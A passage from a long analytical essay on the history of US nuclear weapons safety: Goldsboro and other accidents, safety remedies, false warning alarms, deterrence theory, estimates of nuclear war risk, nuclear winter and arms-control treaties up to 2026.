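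The list's lack of detail is a more serious problem than the accidents it omits. A critique of the list, *U.S. Department of Defense Nuclear Weapons Accidents 1950-1980*, called the Pentagon's summaries "incomplete, uneven, and vague". The entry for Goldsboro, North Carolina, for example, mentions that one bomb came down by parachute with little damage, that the other broke apart, and that there was no explosion, but it does not disclose that either bomb had begun to arm itself.

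### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert lost its right wing and broke up over Goldsboro, killing three of its eight crew. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell from the plane, each about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Sandia's engineers examined the wreckage and the next month wrote a report, which the National Security Archive has published.

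Several things had to happen in sequence before a Mark 39 could explode. Safety pins had to come out of the generator that powered the bomb. A timer had to run while the bomb fell under its parachute, and then start a high-voltage battery. An arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the aircraft, had to be set to "arm".

As the aircraft broke up, cords pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, its parachute opened, and it went through its arming steps much as it would have in a deliberate drop. The bomb landed almost intact and did not explode because its arm/safe switch was still at "safe".

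The first bomb had high-voltage power, but its arm/safe switch was still on "safe". The second bomb's parachute never opened, so the timer did not start the high-voltage battery. When that bomb hit the ground, the shock turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts inside the switch, and the bomb could not have exploded without them.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo titled "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". He found that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Jones wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe (quoted in KVPR, 2013). Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time of the accident, later said that two wires had failed to cross.

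Designers fit several safeguards because some will fail, but the safeguards on the first bomb were less independent than their number suggests. The pins, the parachute and the timer all responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft, which it really had done. The last switch worked, but it was a weak safeguard to depend on. The same type had failed in other incidents, and the second bomb showed that the shock of a crash could turn it. Nobody can give a reliable probability that the first bomb would have exploded, but the margin of safety was much thinner than officials had claimed in 1958.

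A senior commander and Sandia's engineers both wanted to remove the cords that pulled out the pins, which complicates the idea that commanders always wanted speed and engineers always wanted safety. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, asked to remove them in 1959 because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations. A programme to remove them was already under way when the B-52 crashed, and Sandia's engineers urged the Air Force to hurry.

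### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven of the eleven crew on the two planes. The conventional explosives went off in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs according to the Department of Defense, and in three according to the National Security Archive. The explosions scattered plutonium, a danger Strauss had warned of in 1958. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to the United States. One bomb fell into the sea and was not recovered until April.

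Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and fire destroyed its four bombs. The bomber was there as a safety measure. The Strategic Air Command kept one flying over the Thule radar station, which watched for Soviet missiles, to find out what had happened if the station suddenly went silent. If a crash had destroyed the station, headquarters would have lost both sources of information and had good reason to suspect an attack, especially if a bomb had exploded.

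The Pentagon gave the crashes at Palomares and Thule as one reason for ending airborne alert in 1968. The others were its cost and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack, which made keeping bombers in the air less important. It is unclear whether the accidents alone would have ended the programme.

The last accident on the list happened in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman dropped a wrench socket, which bounced and punctured a fuel tank on a Titan II missile. About eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 others. Searchers recovered the warhead intact, with no radioactive contamination.

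### The remedies

A nuclear core explodes only if the conventional explosive around it squeezes it evenly from all sides. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if such a detonation would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The idea was gaining acceptance by 1959. In 1968 the Pentagon set the standard that if the explosive goes off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear explosion equal to more than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The design of the core and explosive must meet this standard without an added safety device.

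The other standards of 1968 dealt with electrical faults. The chance that a faulty component would set off a weapon had to be below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident. Sandia worked out how to meet the second figure in 1972. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel of three physicists led by Sidney Drell, explains the method. Engineers enclose the parts that fire the bomb behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when an operator enters a code, and the other closes only after motion that matches a real flight to the target. Each should fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is less than

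1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The bomb also has a weak link, a part it needs to explode, which breaks early in a fire, so the heat disables the bomb before the strong links fail. This design was meant to prevent a single event from defeating several safeguards, as had happened at Goldsboro.

Another remedy, insensitive high explosive, reduces the risk of scattering plutonium. Ordinary bomb explosive can go off if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, whereas the insensitive kind needs an impact of 1,200 miles an hour or more. Insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the warhead has to be heavier or less powerful.

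Permissive action links are coded locks that guard against deliberate misuse of a weapon, and they would have made little difference in an accident such as a bomber fire. By 1960 the United States was placing nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. American officials feared that an ally might seize one or a disturbed soldier might try to fire one, according to the National Security Archive. President Kennedy stopped sending more until there were plans to fit the locks. His June 1962 order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), required them on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. The locks were still in development the following March, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority. The armed services disliked the idea so much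 that its backers changed the name to one that sounded less restrictive.

The locks spread slowly beyond Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon put off a decision in August 1963 on fitting them to its Minuteman missiles. By 1990 the Drell panel was satisfied with the controls on Air Force bombs and missiles. However, crews on the Navy's missile submarines received launch orders from outside but needed no outside code to carry them out, and the panel asked whether that should continue.

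| Remedy | Main danger | Proposed or ordered | Position in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-point safety | Nuclear explosion after a crash or fire | In discussion by 1959, numerical standard in 1968 | New calculations raised the estimated risk for some warheads |
| Permissive action links | Unauthorised use | Ordered for NATO weapons in 1962 | On Air Force missiles and bombs, but no outside code needed on missile submarines |
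| Isolated firing circuits | Stray electricity in an accident | Developed in 1972, first fitted in 1977 | On 52% of weapons |
| Insensitive high explosive | Scattered plutonium | First fitted in 1979 | On 25% of weapons |

### Why the remedies took so long

Eighteen years after Sandia developed the isolated firing circuit, almost half the arsenal still lacked it. The Drell panel called the system relatively simple and inexpensive and found no technical reason for delay. An earlier presidential commission had found it "distressing" that the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, which by then made the weapons, did not start modifying older ones until 1984.

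Military priorities explain much of the delay. Pentagon policy in 1984 called for as much safety as was "consistent with operational requirements", and the programme for improving existing weapons spent its limited money first on building new ones. Officials also postponed the repairs because they expected to retire many of the old weapons soon, but they then kept the weapons longer than planned.

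In the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers reviewed the arsenal and found that they could not calculate how unsafe any weapon would be in some kinds of accident. Senior officials decided they could order more studies and wait for better weapons, mistakenly treating the fact that no accidental nuclear explosion had ever happened as proof of safety. The engineers found this attitude disturbing and then named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979 and made some changes, but a Sandia history written in 1986 still listed the same four as a concern.

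Safety could conflict with military performance, as it did in the Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the Navy chose ordinary explosive for the missile's new warhead. Using insensitive explosive would have required carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up about a tenth of the missile's range, or making each warhead slightly less powerful. Officials judged the safety benefit negligible because submarines load their missiles at isolated bases. The choice was defensible given what they knew. But the warheads sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could also explode, and by 1990 experts were less sure about the danger of a loading accident.

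The way safety reviews were organised made these choices harder to challenge. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and many members were officers whose careers depended on that service. The Department of Energy could have objected, but its top weapons post had no permanent holder for more than three years before October 1990. The Drell panel wanted independent teams to look for faults in each weapon and to take unresolved disputes to the two department heads. It also wanted a weapon's makers to prove that it was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe.

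Outside pressure could produce faster results than internal warnings. Experts had raised concerns since 1974 about the SRAM-A, a missile that bombers carried on alert at their bases. They feared that a fire or a runway crash could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. In May 1990 Energy Department officials assured senators that every weapon was safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that assurance, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported. The defence secretary took the missile off the alert bombers the next month.

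By 1990, three-dimensional computer models had shown that the older two-dimensional ones were sometimes misleading, and that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was higher for some warheads than experts had believed. Drell's panel still praised the crews' care and professionalism, and noted that no accident had scattered plutonium since 1968. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later concluded that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The end of the Cold War had removed the need for many of the weapons that had not been fixed. The paper's conclusion is more persuasive because the group was critical of the laboratories.

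### False alarms

A warning system can also lead to an unwanted nuclear war if it reports an attack that is not happening. In 1979 the American system used satellites to spot the heat of missile launches and radars to track the missiles in flight. Most of the data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which passed its analysis to command posts at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Both posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

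On 9 November 1979, screens at US command centres showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The alarm ended within minutes because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that explanation.

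In 1979 or 1980, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report an attack by 250 Soviet missiles, a number the aide then raised to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2.26 a.m., which fits the time of the call.

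The June alarm came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events in their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Screens at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because they had no display of what their own equipment was sending.

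Officers at the command posts realised within minutes that the warning was false. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers in the warning followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were shown different attacks. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off during the confusion. Three days later, NORAD ran the equipment the same way to find the fault. The false attack appeared again, and bomber crews started their engines a second time.

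The two senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since people had caught the machines' errors. An official of the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' conclusion is well supported for the alarms as they happened, because nobody called the final conference that would have brought in the president, and bombers can shut down their engines. But the danger would have been greater if a false alarm had coincided with real Soviet launches or a political crisis. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one had briefly appeared to be heading for the United States.

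The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a much worse time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that he had not been certain, but that he distrusted the new system and did not expect an American attack to begin with only five missiles. Ground radars then detected no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently caused the alarm. His superiors might have waited for the radars anyway, so it is too strong to say that he alone prevented a war, but if he had reported a real attack, they would have had only minutes to decide. The public learned of the episode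 only in the 1990s.

### Luck or reliability?

Two theories explain this record differently. High-reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a dangerous technology with almost no serious errors. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions for this, including leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, and learning from accidents and near misses. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems so complicated and fast that small faults combine before anyone understands them.

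The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. He argued that backup systems add complexity and can cause failures of their own, and that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame keep organisations from learning. The bomber at Thule, for example, was a backup for a radar station. The false warning of November 1979 came from a test, and the one in June 1980 travelled in a message meant to check that the lines worked. But backups also ended both alarms. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars helped because they bypassed NORAD's computers, while the safeguards at Goldsboro failed together because they responded to the same event. Backups therefore seem to improve safety if they are independent, but otherwise to give false comfort.

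There is strong evidence that secrecy blocked learning. In the 1950s the armed services were reluctant to share accident data even with Sandia's engineers, who were cleared to see it. The 1959 study recommended that the Pentagon set up a channel for reporting accidents to the agency that designed the weapons. NORAD kept no records of false messages before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year. The Jones memo became public only in 2013, 44 years after Jones wrote it.

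Officials also tended to blame a chip or a technician. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) instead traced the false alarms to faulty procedures and software design. It also found that the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that did not suit its work, and that four offices had divided up the contracts. NORAD did learn from the false alarms. It moved software testing to a separate site, changed the format of its line checks and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct feeds before sending crews to their bombers.

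Those on the high-reliability side reply that no American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, despite crashes, fires and falls. Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory, calls the nuclear safety record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*. The claim is accurate, but the record is limited evidence of safety because a nuclear explosion was possible in at most 18 of the 32 listed accidents. By the same arithmetic as for years without nuclear war, 18 accidents without a nuclear explosion are compatible with a chance of up to about 15% in each. The true figure was probably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from tests and engineering. The accident record cannot show that the weapons met a standard of one in a million, and the Drell panel thought it impossible to confirm such a figure for every kind of accident.

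Safety improved a great deal, which is evidence against the theory that organisations do not learn. Much of the improvement came from exposing fewer weapons to danger. The accidents on the official list almost stopped once the Air Force ended its airborne nuclear alert flights, and the arsenal became safer in the 1990s as the government scrapped old warheads. Better design also helped, and national-security laboratories invented most of it. Their engineers usually saw the dangers early but had no power to take a weapon out of service. Handling mistakes also continued, and in 2007 the Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles between two American bases. In *On the Brink*, a later review, Sagan argued that accidents will keep happening and that no American policy goal requires more than a thousand nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert.

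## Deterrence, the arms race and the agreements that limited it

Nuclear states rely on deterrence to prevent wars that leaders would start on purpose, which locks and safety switches cannot do. Deterrence is the threat to punish an attack so severely that no gain would be worth it. The major powers have not fought a general war since 1945, and defenders of nuclear arsenals regard this as the arsenals' main benefit.

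### The case for deterrence

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), distinguished deterrence from defence. A fortress protects a country because attackers expect to fail, whereas a deterrent force protects it because they expect retaliation. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could still destroy the attacker's cities. If both sides have one, neither gains by striking first.

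Waltz gave several reasons why this makes war less likely. Leaders are more careful when they could lose everything than when they expect an easy victory, as Britain and France did when they blundered into the Crimean War. An attacker also has less to gain, because seizing anything large would invite retaliation and small gains are rarely worth a war. A country with a secure deterrent doesn't need its neighbours' land as a buffer. Relative strength also becomes easier to judge, because missiles don't have to fight other missiles and a rival's better model therefore changes little. By contrast, the new British battleship Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906.

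Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), stressed that the destruction in an all-out nuclear war would be mutual and fast. The Second World War ruined the countries that started it, but the Allies survived and were better off than if they had let Hitler win. Neither side could hope for such an outcome in an all-out nuclear war. A conventional war also takes a long time to do its worst damage, which leaves time to negotiate, whereas a nuclear war could do its worst within days or even hours.

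The peace was incomplete. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their common border in 1969, and in 1973 Syria, which had no nuclear weapons, nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights. Some strategists expected fighting on this scale because, if neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to fight a small conventional one. This idea is known as the stability-instability paradox. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a mathematical model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons sharply lowers the chance of conventional war. On this account, some of the peace came from the same instability that made nuclear war more likely.

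### Would there have been a war anyway?

Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), argued that the postwar world might well have turned out much the same without the bomb. People remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million. The United States and the Soviet Union each dominated their own sphere, and neither had a grievance worth another world war. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Both governments also feared that any conflict would grow into a long war of attrition. Stalin knew how much the United States could produce in such a war, because it had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier more than half a pound a day.

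Jervis replied that a quick victory is sometimes possible, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967. For years, most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe without heavy losses. Without nuclear weapons, both sides would have kept looking for ways to win fast, and one might eventually have thought it had found one. This is a strong reply, especially for the later decades of the Cold War, when fewer leaders remembered 1945. Still, if a third world war was already unlikely, as Mueller argued, nuclear weapons can have removed only a small danger, and they introduced the danger of nuclear war.

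Mueller is equally sceptical about the new danger. In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs, 2018), he notes that feared disasters such as accidental war and nuclear terrorism have not happened, and concludes that either we are the luckiest people in history or experts have overstated the risks. But even at a constant risk of 1% a year, getting this far without a nuclear war would not have taken extraordinary luck.

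Statistical comparisons of countries have not settled whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war was more likely when only one of two countries had nuclear weapons, and much less likely when both did. Bell and Miller (2013), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that a computational error had inflated the second effect by a factor of several million, and that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. A later reanalysis, *Does the bomb really embolden?*, criticised their methods and found a robust deterrent effect. Only nine countries have the bomb, and few of them are serious rivals, so it is not surprising that a change of method can reverse the result.

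### Is such a long peace surprising?

The long peace may not need a special explanation at all. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested a model that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century. In this model, wars start at random at a constant rate, and the probability that a war kills *x* soldiers is proportional to

*x*^(−α)

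Clauset estimated the power-law exponent for war sizes, α, at about 1.53 for the larger wars in a list of 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. With an exponent that low, most wars are fairly small and a few are enormous, so long quiet periods are normal even if the underlying danger never changes.

Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which placed it in the deadliest quarter. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he repeatedly simulated history, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but drawing each death toll at random from the historical list. About 62% of the simulations contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. If the danger has stayed constant, the chance of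 a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43% in any century.

In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimates that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before this method could distinguish it from chance. He adds that a model that included who was fighting and why might need less time.

Other statisticians do find a change. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) estimated from the data when the pattern of deaths shifted, and found changes around 1910 and 1950, among other dates. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found little evidence of a decline in raw deaths, but some after adjusting for world population. Clauset distrusts that adjustment because the population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces an apparent decline.

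None of these studies tests deterrence directly. They pool wars from around the world, mostly between countries without nuclear weapons, so a change in relations between two superpowers could be hard to detect. But they do show that the length of the peace alone is poor evidence that deterrence caused it.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Waltz cites the crisis as evidence that nuclear weapons make states exceedingly cautious, and the two leaders' conduct mostly supports him. Kennedy decided against the air strikes he had first favoured. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Jervis observes that the more historians learn about the crisis,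 the more it looks like a compromise rather than an American victory.

But deterrence works on people who can weigh the consequences, and not everyone with a nuclear weapon could. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the B-59, the submarine with the nuclear torpedo, to surface. The submarine was stiflingly hot and out of contact with Moscow. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought war might have begun, until Vasily Arkhipov, the other senior officer, calmed him down. The story rests on a few recollections that disagree on details, so nobody can be sure how close Savitsky came to firing. But the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have stopped him, because neither knew what was happening on board.

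Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one in three and even". The arsenals that restrained the crisis had also helped cause it, since Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to offset a large American lead.

### Estimates of the annual risk

Some researchers estimate the probability of nuclear war by splitting the path to it into steps. In 2008 Hellman, whose later estimate of 1% a year appears above, counted three incidents in 50 years that might have set off a crisis like the Cuban one, or 6% a year. He assumed that one in three such incidents would do so. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that first use would lead to full-scale war. The lowest estimate is therefore

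0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

or 0.02% a year, and the highest is 0.5%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different path, in which the United States or Russia launches its missiles because of a false alarm. They drew on the American record of alarms from 1977 to 1983.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed nuclear specialists and forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median forecaster gave 1%.

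| Estimate | Method | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Chain of steps | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | Model of false alarms | US–Russian war by mistake | From well under 0.1% to about 7% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Judgement based on past crises | Full-scale war from any cause | About 0.3% to 3% |
| Specialists, 2024 | Survey | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.2% |
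| Forecasters, 2024 | Survey | More than 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because they concern different events. Each also depends on judgement at a crucial step. Even the lowest central estimate, from the forecasters, implies a chance of about 4% over an 85-year life.

Wargames offer some evidence about one step, the escalation from conventional to nuclear war. Lewis-Jones cites a wargame of a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. That 20% rate is not an estimate of the real probability, because the designers chose the starting conditions and the players faced no real consequences.

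### Fewer wars and a greater worst case

Deterrence can make war rarer and still increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight once every 50 years on average, and that each war would kill 50 million people, an average of 1 million deaths a year. Suppose also that nuclear weapons reduce the rate to one war in 1,000 years, but that the war kills 5 billion. The average rises to 5 million deaths a year, even though war is 20 times rarer. These figures are invented, but with figures like these Waltz and his critics could both be right. Most generations living under nuclear deterrence would see no great-power war and could reasonably believe that deterrence worked.

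Nuclear winter makes a death toll of 5 billion conceivable. According to this theory, smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated the effects of six amounts of soot with a climate model and used the results to calculate how much food the world could produce from crops, livestock and fisheries. Three of their scenarios show the range of outcomes.

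| War | Weapons | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

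Critics dispute the estimates of both soot and famine. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated fires from a war like the one in the smallest scenario and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock and others answered that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. The famine figures assume that international trade in food stops, and better planning or emergency foods could save many people. The largest scenario also uses more warheads than the total of about 3,600 that the United States and Russia now have deployed. Jervis had already rejected the idea of a total nuclear winter that would exterminate humanity, though he expected worldwide effects ten times greater than those of any earlier war.

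Lewis-Jones's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* relies on the models that predict billions of deaths but concedes that nobody can know, since no such war has ever happened. If the objections are right, the famine could be much smaller than predicted, but the largest scenario would still include 360 million direct deaths, about seven times the toll of the Second World War.

### The missile gap

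Fear of falling behind drove much of the arms race, and that fear was sometimes groundless. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The next month a panel of experts sent President Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned that Soviet missiles could soon threaten America's bombers on the ground. By 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1961. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

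American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. By September 1961 they had photographed enough of the Soviet Union for US intelligence agencies to cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, who analysed nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the satellites had found only four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

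Meanwhile the American stockpile had grown from about 5,500 nuclear weapons in 1957 to about 22,000 in 1961. Only part of that growth was a response to the supposed gap, since some of it followed from earlier decisions. The build-up continued after the reason for urgency disappeared, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the country was. Within a year Khrushchev was shipping missiles to Cuba, and over the following decade the Soviet Union built more intercontinental missiles than the United States had.

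The satellites that disproved the missile gap came from a secret national-security programme, which deserves credit for them. Intelligence agencies have also made the opposite mistake, underestimating the Soviet missile build-up of the late 1960s. A more recent forecast seems to have been too high, like the missile gap estimates. About five years ago the Pentagon predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that this has not happened.

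### What the agreements achieved

The governments that built the arsenals also negotiated limits on them. During the Cuban crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scientists had been finding fallout in milk and children's teeth, and the public was alarmed. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, because it allowed tests underground. The American Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that underground testing would continue vigorously.

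Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The superpowers had an interest in keeping the group small. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan. Waltz, who thought a few more nuclear states might be a good thing, pointed out in 1981 that few countries were close to getting the bomb.

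Satellites made it possible to limit missiles. The Baruch Plan had failed partly because Stalin would not admit inspectors, but a satellite could count missile silos without anyone's permission. In 1972 the superpowers froze the number of their missile launchers, tightly restricted missile defences, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Under the logic of deterrence, missile defences were dangerous because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. But the freeze applied to launchers rather than warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile.

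The world's nuclear stockpile fell from about 70,300 warheads in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). Most of the fall came in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended and when the United States and Russia had far more weapons than they needed, although officials often credit arms control. Treaties made some of the cuts easier to check and harder to reverse. START I, signed in 1991, cut the long-range arsenals and stayed in force until 2009 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Its successor, START II, would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads each, but it never took effect, and Russia withdrew from it in 2002.

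The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme has the strongest claim to have reduced catastrophic risk. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left nuclear weapons in several new countries that could barely pay the people guarding them. The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to spend Pentagon money on securing and destroying the weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy more than 900 intercontinental missiles. In 1994 an American team also removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, from a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan. Under a separate deal, Russia turned 500 tonnes of uranium from its weapons into fuel for American power stations.

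*Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)* reports that even Mueller, who considers most efforts to control nuclear weapons irrelevant, praises Nunn–Lugar. Without it, Russia would presumably have secured some of the weapons itself, but more slowly and at a time when it was nearly bankrupt. The programme suited both governments. The United States feared that terrorists or hostile states would obtain the weapons, and Russia needed the money and was scrapping many of them anyway. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013, when it could afford to do the work alone and no longer wanted Americans at its military sites. The older agreements also lasted because they served each side's interests, and they became fragile when those interests changed.

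### After New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), from two days after the expiry, mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. According to an article by US senator Edward Markey, which Lebanon24's *تقرير* summarises, Russia had earlier proposed that both countries keep to the limits voluntarily, and Trump refused.

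In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

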